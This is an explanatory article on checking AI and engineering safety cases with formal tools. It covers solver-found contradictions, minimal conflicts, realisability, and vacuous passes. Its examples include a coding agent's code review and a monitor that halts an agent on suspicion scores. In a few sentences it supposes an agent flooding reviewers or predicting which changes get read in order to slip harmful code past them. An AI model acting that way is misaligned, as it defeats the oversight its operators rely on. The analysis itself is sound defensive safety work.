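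Graydon also worries that formalisation could make a system less safe. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors use safety cases, often for years after approval, and many never learned to read formal logic. If they misunderstand a formal argument, they may introduce more safety errors than the prover finds. Engineers may also not want formal arguments. One research group in the survey asked for a formal argument with informal arguments supporting its premises, and reported that some of its industrial partners saw no use in the formal part.

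The fallacy counts are weak evidence because they cover only three arguments and include only the fallacies that human readers noticed. Greenwell's two reviewers each missed fallacies that the other found, and Graydon accepts that nobody knows how reliably people spot formal fallacies. But Rushby's evidence is also weak, because it is largely his own experience of proving things about software. He called for experiments in 2010, and Graydon credits him as the only author in the survey who plainly admitted that the benefit was a hypothesis.

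Graydon proposed several such experiments. In one, two groups of volunteers would review the same argument, one looking only for informal fallacies and the other for both formal and informal ones. The difference in time would show how much work a program could save, and any formal fallacies the second group missed would be errors that a program could catch. In another, people from the professions that use safety cases would read either a formal or an informal version of an argument, and researchers would compare the two groups' speed and comprehension.

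Most of the drawbacks on Graydon's list come from replacing a prose argument with a formal one. Translating only the assumptions, and keeping the prose as the official version, avoids much of this while still letting a program look for contradictions. Most managers could follow four lines of arithmetic like those for the coding agent. The program must test whether the assumptions can all be true at once. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues put a different check at the core of a correct assurance case, namely whether the top claim logically follows, but that check will succeed for any contradictory set of assumptions because every claim follows from a contradiction.

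One of Graydon's warnings applies even to this modest version. People cannot safely leave the formal part to a program and review only the rest, because some errors lie in how the argument uses a premise. In his example, engineers measured a program's running times on the false assumption that nothing ever interrupts it. A4 carries the same risk, because the 99% may be accurate for the trial but wrong for a reviewer at the end of a busy day.

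In *Informing Assurance Case Review Through a Formal Interpretation of GSN Core Logic*, Bandur and McDermid (2015) translated part of GSN into logic and worked out which conditions guarantee that an argument is internally consistent. They then turned these conditions into a set of systematic questions about ordinary prose arguments. A reviewer must be able to answer yes to all of them before believing that the argument contains no inconsistency. This approach could satisfy both sides, because the logicians do their work once and reviewers of later cases need only the questions. For the coding agent, one such question might be whether "review" means the same thing in the safeguards section as in the report on the trial.

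Bandur and McDermid combine several contexts by pooling the definitions and axioms of each. Contexts that are consistent separately may conflict when pooled, so reviewers should ask about the combination as well as each part. The answers are still human judgements about prose and may be wrong, but a fixed list at least ensures that someone considers each condition.

### Proving an AI system safe in a described world

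The most ambitious proposals would formalise far more than a list of assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper, argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in advanced AI. Its approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. For an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the specification would require the system to reject dangerous sequences.

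The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, which therefore takes the place of a safety case's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a strength, because regulators and the public can examine and challenge assumptions that someone has written down. They also show how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

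(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate ε of one in a thousand, the bound is about 90% over a hundred steps but only about 37% over a thousand. A contradictory model describes no possible world, so it is wrong at every step. That makes ε 1 and the bound zero, even if the proof is flawless.

The way the formal definition represents uncertainty could let in a contradiction. For each state of the world and each action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A set is useful when nobody can predict people precisely, because the model can include a range of behaviour and the verifier must then establish safety for every distribution in the set. But the definition doesn't rule out an empty set. The verifier's result would then be vacuous because there would be no distributions to check, just as a safety argument is vacuous if its set of hazards is empty.

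For example, suppose one team writes into the model that when an alarm sounds, the operator stops the AI agent within a minute with a probability of at least 90%. Another team, using staff records, adds that at night the probability is at most 60%. No distribution satisfies both constraints, so the set of allowed distributions for night-time alarms is empty, while the rest of the model works normally. If the specification scores a plan by its lowest probability of avoiding harm across the set, any plan that leads to a night-time alarm would receive a perfect score from that point on, because the lowest value in an empty set of probabilities is 1 by the usual mathematical convention. A planner that searches for high-scoring actions could then select these plans, so even a rare contradiction could matter a great deal.

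The remedy is to require the world model to return a non-empty set of distributions for every state the system can reach and every action it can take there. World models that always return exactly one distribution meet this requirement automatically, though they may still be false. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. In their driving example, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold on the road. A monitor that compared events with the model's predictions would detect an empty set, since no event could match it, but only once the system was in use.

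Critics have concentrated on whether a world model could be true. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone must still convince him that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to study specific threats directly. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. A commenter replied that physicists do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws that govern everyday life. That reply doesn't go far enough because, as Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

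People are even harder to describe. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a set of possible behaviours wide enough to include whatever people will actually do. If the set is too narrow, the guarantee rests on a false assumption, but if it includes everything a person might conceivably do, the verifier may be unable to prove anything useful, since some of those behaviours would help the system cause harm.

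Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, but it doesn't show that the explicit version will be accurate enough to support a guarantee. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish that a world model is safe, because errors elsewhere, such as in memory or planning, can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can also analyse formally, and refine them as they interact with their surroundings. Each refinement would change the assumptions behind the guarantee, so developers would have to repeat the consistency check after every update.

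## Finding a contradiction and repairing the case

A solver tests a set of assumptions by searching for a witness, a concrete situation in which all of them hold. For the coding agent, a situation assigns a number to each of the four quantities in the formulas, such as m (changes merged per day) and r (changes reviewed). If the solver finds numbers that satisfy every formula, it returns them, and anyone can confirm by substitution that the formulas are consistent. If it proves that no such numbers exist, the formulas contradict one another. It may also stop without an answer.

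The translator should add background facts that are too obvious to state in a safety case, such as that no count is negative and that reviewers cannot catch more harmful changes than they read. Otherwise a solver could find the assumptions consistent only because it allowed an impossible value, such as minus fifty merged changes a day. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes VERIMED, a program that checks requirements for medical devices. A language model translates the requirements into formulas, and a solver tests them together with a shared list of background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative.

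For the coding agent, the solver reports a contradiction. The company merges 1,000 changes a day (A3) and reviews every change it merges (A1), but its reviewers can handle only 400 (A2):

1,000 = m ≤ r ≤ 400

Any two of these assumptions can be true together, so comparing them in pairs would not reveal the contradiction. Ten reviewers can read every change if the company merges only 400. The company can merge 1,000 changes and review them all if it has more reviewers, or it can merge 1,000 with ten reviewers if 600 go unread. Larger groups of assumptions soon become too numerous to check by hand, since a hundred assumptions form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 groups of three.

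### Shrinking the contradiction

When a hundred assumptions are inconsistent, the safety case's authors need to find which ones conflict. Many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset that is already contradictory, but the core may include assumptions that play no part in the contradiction. The authors need a minimal conflict, a contradictory set that becomes consistent if they remove any one of its members.

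Reviewers can find a minimal set of contradictory assumptions by removing one assumption at a time and running the solver on the rest. If the rest are still contradictory, they leave that assumption out for good. If the rest are consistent, they put it back before trying the next one.

| Assumption removed | Solver's answer for the rest | What the authors do |
|---|---|---|
| A4 (99% detection) | Contradictory | Leave A4 out |
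| A1 (every change reviewed) | Consistent, e.g. m = 1,000, r = 400 | Put A1 back |
| A2 (at most 400 reviews) | Consistent, e.g. m = 1,000, r = 1,000 | Put A2 back |
| A3 (1,000 merges) | Consistent, e.g. m = 400, r = 400 | Put A3 back |

A1, A2 and A3 remain. The detection rate plays no part in the conflict, so no argument about the review trial will resolve it.

One pass through the list is enough. An assumption is put back because the others were consistent without it, and they remain consistent after later deletions because any subset of a consistent set is consistent. The same fact simplifies the check Rushby wants for premises that reviewers can switch off. If the solver finds a witness with every premise switched on, switching some off cannot create a contradiction.

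Checking a hundred assumptions takes about a hundred solver runs. This is easy for simple arithmetic, but *A Scalable Algorithm for Minimal Unsatisfiable Core Extraction* describes the general problem as very hard, and each run can be slow on large industrial formulas. Starting from the solver's core instead of the full list reduces the number of runs.

Halving the list can be faster still, but it fails when the contradiction depends on assumptions from both halves. Siemens' *Formal Tech Tip* advises engineers who verify chip designs to test each half of their constraints separately, then split the faulty half again. If a single constraint is to blame, it says, a thousand constraints need at most 15 runs. But if the coding assumptions are split into A1 and A2 on one side and A3 and A4 on the other, both halves pass, so the search can't tell which half to split next.

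A set can also contain several minimal conflicts. Suppose the coding case has a fifth assumption, that the company tests every change before merging it and its test servers can handle 600 a day. This conflicts with A3 alone. A single pass of deletion finds either this conflict or the one about reviewers, depending on the order in which the assumptions are tried. *Improving MUC extraction thanks to local search* (2013) describes the usual remedy, which is to find one conflict, relax it until it is consistent, and repeat until none remains. Listing every conflict before repairing any may be impractical, because their number can grow exponentially. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) calls an assumption critical if it belongs to every conflict, as A3 does here. Lowering the forecast to 400 merges a day resolves both conflicts, whereas hiring reviewers would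 still leave 400 changes a day waiting for the test servers.

A contradiction may exist only in the formulas, so someone should reread the original sentences behind it before repairing anything. VERIMED has a partial test for this, in which the language model translates each requirement five times and the solver looks for a situation that one translation allows and another forbids. Hall and Eiers tried it on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine and found such disagreements in 12. In one case, the requirements set limits for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, so a rate of exactly 200 could belong to either range. The model then rewrote the 12 requirements using the solver's examples, after which all the translations agreed. Agreement is only modest evidence that a translation is right, since one model can make the same mistake five times.

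### Choosing which assumption to give up

Removing any one of A1, A2 and A3 makes the coding assumptions consistent, so logic alone doesn't determine which one to remove. A rule to remove as few assumptions as possible doesn't determine it either, because each option removes exactly one.

Software can choose which assumption to drop if the authors supply preferences. Rushby mentions weighted MaxSAT, in which people weight each assumption and the solver keeps a consistent set with the greatest total weight. Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain, which *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes, uses a ranking instead. It adds assumptions from the most to the least preferred until they conflict. With the ranking A1, A4, A2, A3, it would drop the forecast of 1,000 merges.

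These methods suit problems in which the constraints are preferences. Someone configuring a computer may want it to be light, powerful and cheap, and can say which of these matters least. But ranking assumptions by preference is dangerous in a safety case. If ten reviewers really can read only 400 changes a day, deleting A2 makes the document consistent but doesn't give them more time to read. The company can change the facts by hiring fifteen more reviewers or capping merges at 400, but it has to actually do so, not just edit the assumption.

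It therefore helps to separate facts that the company cannot change from plans that it can. *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) uses a definition of conflict, also due to Junker, that makes this separation. Some constraints belong to a fixed background, and the software looks for conflicts only among the rest. In the coding case, how fast a person can review code belongs in the background, while the number of reviewers and merges does not. Whoever writes the safety case should test the background by itself first, because no change of plan can help if the background is already contradictory.

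Teams may also wrongly blame the assumption they added last. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) checks a language model's answers by adding each one to the answers already accepted and running the solver again. A safety team could do the same after every edit. If the old assumptions were consistent, every conflict must involve the new one, which makes conflicts easy to locate. But the new assumption may be the true one. If the team enters A1, A2 and A3 in that order, the solver reports a contradiction when the team adds the merge forecast, but if the team enters the staffing plan last, the solver reports it then.

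Some logics resolve conflicts automatically, for example by letting "penguins cannot fly" override "birds can fly". Rushby considers these logics unnecessary and even undesirable for evaluating a finished safety case. He wants a tool to alert people to the inconsistency so that they can agree on a revision and then reason from it using classical logic. This is slower, but the people involved may know things that no ranking contains, such as whether the merge forecast was a commitment to customers or a guess.

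### What the repair does to the claim

Suppose the company drops A1. It still merges 1,000 changes a day, but its ten reviewers now read a random 400 of them. The solver immediately finds a witness with m = 1,000 and r = 400.

The original argument concluded that at most 1% of the agent's harmful changes reach the product. This no longer follows. A harmful change now has a 40% chance that someone reads it and, if so, a 99% chance that the reader catches it:

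0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396

About 60% of harmful changes therefore get through. If one change in 10,000 is harmful and the company works every day of the year, the agent writes about 36.5 harmful changes a year. The number that reach the product is:

- with every change reviewed: 36.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.4 a year
- with a random 400 reviewed: 36.5 × 0.604 ≈ 22 a year

After the repair, the assumptions are consistent, but the product is about sixty times less safe in this respect than was stated in the safety case. It was never as safe as stated, because ten people could not have read 1,000 changes a day.

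A solver can show that the repaired assumptions no longer support the old claim. The authors add the denial of the claim to those assumptions and ask the solver for a scenario that satisfies them all. Any such scenario is a counterexample, such as a day on which the agent writes ten harmful changes, the reviewers happen to receive four of them and catch all four, and the other six reach the product. The authors must run the consistency check first, because contradictory assumptions, like the original ones, would yield no counterexample to any claim.

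Counterexamples may also help with the repair. Hall and Eiers had a language model answer 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation, and let it revise the answers that a solver rejected. The model ended with 55.4% of its answers correct without feedback, 80.0% when it received a list of the requirements it had violated, and 98.5% when it also received a concrete counterexample. The same solver supplied the feedback and marked the answers, so any error in the formulas would have affected both.

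The authors of the coding case now need a claim that their assumptions support. They could state plainly that review catches about 40% of harmful changes. They could also claim that the company would soon notice a misbehaving agent. If the company shuts the agent down the first time a reviewer catches a harmful change, and harmful changes occur independently of one another, the average number merged before then is:

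0.604 / 0.396 ≈ 1.5

The reviewers would make their first catch after about 25 days on average. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the harm, since an attacker may need only one back door. The new claim also needs new assumptions, including that the agent cannot predict which changes the reviewers will read.

The other repairs could preserve the 1% figure. Capping merges at 400 does so but cuts the agent's planned output by 60%. Hiring fifteen reviewers preserves both the figure and the output, if the new reviewers are as good as those in the trial.

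### Contradictions between words

The conflict in the coding case is numerical, but many claims in safety cases don't involve numbers. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, developed a way to check claims such as "the software is fit for purpose". Their tool stores an object, a property and an environment for each statement. Their main example is about ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones. The object is ArduCopter's software, the property is "fit for purpose" and the environment is the one its developers intend it for. The people writing a safety case enter these labels themselves or let a language model suggest them.

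The tool then turns the whole case into a logic program. Evidence becomes facts, argument steps become rules, and defeaters become constraints that count against the claims they challenge. The program uses answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming that handles exceptions and incomplete information well. It can treat a statement as false when it can't prove the statement true, and withdraw a conclusion when someone adds new information. The solver, s(CASP), works backwards from a question and shows its reasoning as a readable tree.

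Such a solver can detect contradictions between ordinary words only if someone writes rules for them. An earlier paper, *Semantic Analysis of Assurance Cases using s(CASP)* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of "good driver" and "bad driver", which are just two different symbols in logic until someone adds a rule that nobody can be both. The 2024 paper suggests similar rules against calling the same thing "safe" and "hazardous", or giving it both "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks". Another rule flags a case that mixes argument templates meant for different levels of rigour in aviation software. Each rule contains variables, so it applies to every object in the case.

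Other rules detect gaps. The ArduCopter case has to show that the software can safely carry out surveillance flights on its own. In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues describe its three branches, which are meant to establish that the developers captured the intended behaviour correctly, that the software implements it, and that the software has no unacceptable effects. In one demonstration, the solver traced a failed check to a missing statement that the software is innocuous. In another, it found no statement that the security assessment was complete. A reviewer would want to know about both omissions, but neither is a contradiction.

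The consistency rules can find only the kinds of conflict that someone has anticipated. No two of A1, A2 and A3 are opposites, so a list of opposites would miss the conflict in the coding case. Someone would have to write a rule that compares workload with capacity, and a person who thought of that rule would probably have noticed the problem already. The labels must also match. If one author writes about "the autopilot" and another about "the flight software", a rule about a single object will not connect them. But a rule written after one mistake can catch the same mistake in every later version of the case and in other cases from the same field.

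Nobody seems to have measured how well this works. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors, but give no count of the contradictions their tool found or missed. On their project's web page, *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby list a newer application, an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked certain dangerous capabilities. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to structure that argument. So the method has been applied to AI safety cases, but this doesn't show how reliably its consistency rules catch errors.

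Researchers could measure this by planting errors and counting how many the tool finds. Hall and Eiers did this with their dialysis requirements, although they planted plausible safety defects rather than deliberate contradictions. They altered each of the 64 requirements in turn, for example by changing a threshold or reversing an action. All 64 altered sets remained consistent, so the consistency check caught none of the defects. For example, one requirement specified disconnection and an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and reversing it created no conflict with any other requirement. VERIMED found 63 of the 64 defects, but only by comparing each altered requirement with the correct original, which a new safety case does not have.

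### Timeouts and absurd witnesses

For formulas as simple as those in the coding case, a solver will always reach an answer given enough time and memory. But if the formulas can make unrestricted statements about "every change" and "some reviewer", or multiply unknown whole numbers together, no program can settle every case. If the solver returns "unknown" or has to be stopped, the team should record the assumptions as unchecked. Hall and Eiers followed this principle when they counted the language model's answers as correct only if the solver had confirmed them.

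Simpler formulas may produce an answer where the full ones do not. The inequality for A1 follows from the fuller statement about individual changes, so if the inequalities contradict each other, the fuller statements do too. But a witness for the inequalities does not prove that the fuller statements are consistent, because the details the inequalities leave out could still conflict.

A correct witness can still be useless. If the authors remove A3 and check whether the other three assumptions are consistent, the solver may set all four quantities to zero. The company then merges and reviews nothing, and the assumption that reviewers catch 99% of harmful changes holds trivially because there are none to catch. This witness proves that the three assumptions are consistent, but not that they can hold together when the company is using the coding agent. The authors should therefore require a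 witness that resembles a working day, for example one with at least 300 merges and at least one harmful change among those reviewed.

Hall and Eiers's dialysis requirements show why such requests matter. The original 64 requirements were consistent. One tells the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the venous line falls below a lower limit. Another states that the pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The pressure is therefore above the limit in every witness, and a request for a witness with low pressure would fail. Hall and Eiers recommend that an engineer find out whether whoever wrote the requirements meant to exclude low pressure or made one of them too strong.

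### Requirements that no system can meet

A witness shows that things could go well in at least one situation. A system has to cope with whatever situation arises. A set of requirements is realisable if some system could satisfy them whatever its surroundings do. Let x be what the surroundings do, y the system's response, and R(x, y) the statement that together they meet the requirements:

- Consistent: for some x, there is a y such that R(x, y).
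- Realisable: for every x, there is a y such that R(x, y).

*Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) gives the example of a component that receives a whole number and must output another whole number half as large. The requirement is consistent because an input of 2 allows an output of 1, but it isn't realisable because no whole number is half of 3. A system that runs over time must also choose each response without knowing what will happen next.

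The coding company could make this mistake while repairing its case. Suppose it replaces the forecast of 1,000 merges with a promise to review and merge every harmless change on the day the agent submits it. The new assumptions are consistent, because they could all hold if the agent submitted only 300 changes. But the company doesn't control how many changes the agent submits. If the agent submits 1,000, the ten reviewers cannot keep the promise. An agent trying to get a change past them would have a reason to submit that many.

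The flight control paper reports a real error of this type. Two requirements for calculating a value called a gain could not both be met when two failure flags were set at once. The engineers who wrote the requirements and those who translated them into formulas had all missed the conflict. A realisability check revealed it, and the experts fixed it by deciding which requirement takes precedence.

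Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, ran the same kind of check on 117 formal requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. One requires the robot to confirm a command immediately if it is ambiguous or risky. Two others require the robot to use more than one means of communication before confirming, if the spoken command is incomplete or background noise drowns it out. When a command is both ambiguous and hard to hear, the robot cannot obey all three requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a revision of the first requirement, but don't report whether it passed when they repeated the check.

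Their other results show how patchy such a check can be. The solver crashed on one group of safety requirements, ran out of time on two, and reported that no robot could satisfy another four from the first moment of operation. It also cannot handle probabilities, so it treated "with probability above 0.9" as "always" and tested stricter requirements than the original ones. Chakraborty and colleagues checked each of their six categories separately, so they could not have found a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement, for example.

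They attribute the failures at the first moment to missing assumptions about the robot's starting state. Repairing these failures means adding an assumption, whereas repairing a contradiction means weakening or removing one. The coding company could likewise make its promise realisable by assuming that the agent never submits more than 400 changes a day. The promise would then pass the solver's check, but unless the company enforces the limit, the safety case would depend on the agent keeping to it voluntarily, even though the case is supposed to guard against that agent.

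## Detecting properties that hold only trivially

Even when a witness proves the assumptions consistent, a claim proved from them may have nothing to do with the safeguard it mentions. Chip designers ran into this problem in the 1990s, when they began to use model checking. A model checker takes a description of a system's states and the possible steps between them, and tests a property on every run, meaning every sequence of states the system could go through. (The "model" is this description, not an AI model.) If some run violates the property, the checker returns that run as a counterexample, but if the property passes, it returns no explanation. *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*, by Simmonds, Davies and colleagues, shows that a pass can mislead, because "every request is eventually acknowledged" is true of a system that never receives a request.

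Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always indicated a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the design's environment. The figure is an estimate from practice at one company and covers only runs made before engineers had corrected their early mistakes. Vacuous passes were still common enough that developers added checks for them to their tools, and according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checking is now a standard step in commercial model checkers. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) describes how one of them, JasperGold, tests whether the "if" part of each property can ever be true.

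### Replacing a part and checking again

Suppose a monitor gives each action of an AI agent a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and raises an alarm if the score is above 10. Perhaps the scale once ran to 100 and nobody updated the threshold. The safety case relies on this property:

> Whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the agent is halted at the next step.

The property passes because no run contains an alarm. It would pass even if nobody had connected the alarm to the mechanism that halts the agent.

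A property holds vacuously if it holds and would still hold no matter what replaced one of its parts. There are infinitely many possible replacements, so nobody can try them all. But Beer and colleagues proved that, for a large class of properties, trying "true" and "false" is enough if the part occurs only once. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended this result to a richer logic.

The part's polarity determines which of the two to use. A part has positive polarity if making it true in more situations could only make the property easier to satisfy, as with "halted", and negative polarity if this could only make the property harder to satisfy, as with "alarm". The hardest replacement is "false" for a positive part and "true" for a negative one, and a property that passes with the hardest replacement will pass with any other.

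| Part | Replacement | What the property becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "halted" | false | The monitor never raises an alarm | Passes |
| "alarm" | true | The agent is halted at every step after the first | Fails |

The property still passes when "false" replaces "halted", so the original pass gave no information about halting. The failure in the other row shows that "alarm" does matter, so the engineer would examine the alarm condition next.

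A part that occurs several times in a property can have both polarities, and replacing it with constants is then not enough to test for vacuity. For example, the property "either the agent is halted at every step or it is halted at none" passes with either "true" or "false" in place of "halted". It still isn't vacuous, because it fails with "the score is above 5", which may be true at one step and false at the next. Replacing the part with a new variable that can take either value at each step covers all replacements at once. Simmonds and colleagues define vacuity this way.

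Checking every part of a property can take one extra model-checking run per part. *LASA* (2025) restates Kupferman and Vardi's results, in which the total time is proportional to the time for one check multiplied by the length of the property. The exception is a part that appears more than once in a property written in a branching-time logic, which can describe the choices open to a system at each state as well as single runs. Checking such a part is co-NP-complete, so no known method is always fast.

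Simmonds and colleagues avoid some of the extra runs by using the unsatisfiable core that the solver produces when the property first passes. In the alarm example, the core contains only the facts that scores stop at 10 and that an alarm requires more. If "halted" doesn't appear in the core, the property would pass with anything in its place, so "halted" is idle. This shortcut can miss some idle parts, because the core may include them.

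### Asking for an interesting witness

When a replacement makes the property fail, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates the altered property. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness. Replacing "halted" with "false" gives the property "the monitor never raises an alarm", so a counterexample is a run in which the monitor raises one. If the original property holds, the agent is halted at the next step of that run, and an engineer can read the run to see the safeguard working.

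No such run exists while the threshold is out of reach. Suppose the engineer lowers the threshold so that any score of 8 or more triggers an alarm, then checks the original property again. The property might now fail, with a counterexample in which the agent gets a score of 9 and the monitor raises an alarm, but the agent carries out one more queued command before it stops. The system already had this fault before the change, but the vacuous pass hid it.

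The engineer then makes the halt clear the queue. The property passes, and the model checker can produce an interesting witness:

1. The score is 3 and the agent is running.
2. The score is 9 and the monitor raises an alarm.
3. The agent is halted.

This run proves that the property no longer holds only trivially, but it isn't evidence that 8 is a sensible threshold, which depends on how the monitor scores real attacks.

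### When the assumptions remove the runs

A model checker also accepts constraints on the system's environment, and these can contradict one another. For example, one constraint might require the operator's console to always answer within one step, while another keeps the console offline for the first ten steps after an alarm. If a third constraint puts an alarm at the start of every run, no run satisfies all three, so every property passes by the principle of explosion.

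The system with the unreachable alarm, by contrast, still had many runs. Only properties that depended on an alarm held trivially, so a proof that the agent never deletes its logs would still have been informative. An engineer can tell the two faults apart by checking the property "false", which fails if the system has at least one run.

That test is necessary but not sufficient. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example from automated driving. A safety controller has to override the ordinary driving software when the car might hit a stationary obstacle. The controller in the example is faulty because it checks that the car will not reach the obstacle before the next decision, but not that the car could still stop afterwards.

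In one version of the example, the engineers assume that the driving software never commands the car to travel further than its braking distance before the next decision, and that obstacles are never closer than the braking distance. These assumptions keep the car safe whatever the controller does, so a theorem prover certifies the faulty controller. Runs exist, but the car never moves in any of them. It starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so the assumption about the driving software prevents it from setting off. Selvaraj and colleagues propose removing the controller from the description and trying the proof again. If the proof still works, the original proof was no evidence about the controller.

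Another version drops the assumption about the driving software, and the faulty controller passes for a subtler reason. Suppose the car is at rest one metre from an obstacle and accelerates at 1.8 m/s² for one second. It travels 0.9 metres and reaches 1.8 m/s. If it can brake at 3 m/s², it needs this distance to stop:

1.8² / (2 × 3) = 0.54 metres

Only 0.1 metres remain, so the car will hit the obstacle. But the engineers assumed that obstacles are always at least a braking distance away, which now excludes every run in which the obstacle stays where it is and leaves only those in which it has moved out of the way. They meant the assumption to exclude obstacles that appear suddenly, but it also excludes the crashes that the controller causes.

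Selvaraj and colleagues require an additional proof that the car never gets into a position where the assumption would force the obstacle to move. The faulty controller fails this test, and a corrected one, which always leaves enough room to stop, passes. Someone writing a control argument for an AI agent could make the same mistake. If they assume that the agent always acts slowly enough for the monitor to score each action, the proof won't cover any run in which the agent acts faster than that.

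### Changing the system instead of the property

Removing the controller is a simple form of coverage check. Kupferman (2006) argues in *Sanity checks in formal verification* that coverage and vacuity checks are essentially the same kind of test, since both repeat the verification after a deliberate change. Vacuity checks change the property, while coverage checks change the system to find components that do not affect the result.

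The repaired alarm property shows why an engineer needs both checks. Suppose somebody alters the system so that the agent halts for one step after an alarm and then resumes. The property still passes, because it only requires the agent to be halted at the next step. A vacuity check finds nothing wrong, since every part of the property affects whether it passes. Checking the property against the altered system reveals that the engineer forgot to require the agent to stay halted until a person releases it.

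Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, used this method on properties that a language model had written for chip designs. In each round, their program made 20 faulty versions of a design, called mutants, and checked whether the properties detected them. It calculated the score as follows:

score = mutants detected / (all mutants − invalid mutants)

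An invalid mutant is no longer a meaningful piece of hardware. If the score was below 85%, the program gave the undetected faults to the language model, which wrote stronger properties.

Six of the seven designs finished with scores between 90% and 100%. The seventh, a memory controller, never scored above 36.8%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain that some of its mutants changed internal timing in ways that had no visible effect within the number of clock cycles the proof explored, so no property could have caught them. Elsewhere, some mutants survived because they changed code that the tool ignores. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the properties are weak. The memory controller's properties could still be weak, though, because a timing fault that is invisible within the explored cycles might cause a failure later.

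### Harmless passes and rival definitions

A property can hold vacuously because the system is safe. Suppose a safety case includes the property "if the agent obtains an administrator's password, it is halted at the next step", and the agent can never obtain one because it has no access to the machine that stores them. The property is vacuous, and the system is safe in this respect. The safety case should still be changed to cite the separation between the agent's machine and the password machine as its evidence. Otherwise somebody might later connect the two, believing that the halt has been proved to work.

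Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC*, found far fewer vacuous passes than Beer and colleagues did. Their tool verifies programs for industrial controllers and works out from each property which conditions must be reachable. For "these two motors never run at the same time", for example, each motor must be able to run. Only 2 of the 207 properties they checked were vacuous, though the check didn't cover another 144. This doesn't show that the problem has become rarer since 1997, because Dantas and colleagues wrote most of the programs and properties themselves for a benchmark, whereas Beer and colleagues' 20% came from first attempts at new designs.

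They describe both vacuous passes as facts about the programs, not errors in the properties. An engineer would still want to know about them. One program is supposed to alternate between two pumps but never runs the second. The other was deliberately sabotaged and never reaches the state in which it should record a fault.

Hand-written rules seem more prone to this problem. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examines formal rules that forbid certain requests for data or services. Before accepting a rule, a program checks that the rule doesn't forbid anything the organisation allows. A rule that applies to no request passes automatically, and 12 of the 113 independently written rules passed this way. One restricted "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. A further test used the informal names from the policy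 document instead of the names in the database, and all six resulting rules passed without applying to any request. The program can detect such rules without extra comparisons by counting how many requests each rule covers during the check.

*Bounded Loops* identifies a similar gap in the software around AI agents. Developers write "gates" that accept or reject an agent's work, but they have no standard tool for testing the gates for vacuity. For instance, a gate that accepts code if no test fails will also accept code that has no tests.

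Logicians disagree about how much to count as vacuous. Consider the property "either the filter is always on or the log is always on", for a system in which both are always on. If either half is replaced with "false", the other half still makes the property true, so the usual definition counts the property as vacuous in each half. Namjoshi argued in *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004) that definitions like this are too broad. Under his narrower definition, a property is vacuous in a part only if no proof of the property uses that part. The example then isn't vacuous, because one proof uses the filter and another uses the log.

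Namjoshi's definition produces fewer warnings about backup safeguards, which engineers include on purpose. The broader definition seems more useful for a safety case, because a reviewer who sees a proof that mentions two safeguards may assume it shows that both work, when it shows only that at least one does. If the case relies on both, its writers should replace "or" with "and" and run the check again.

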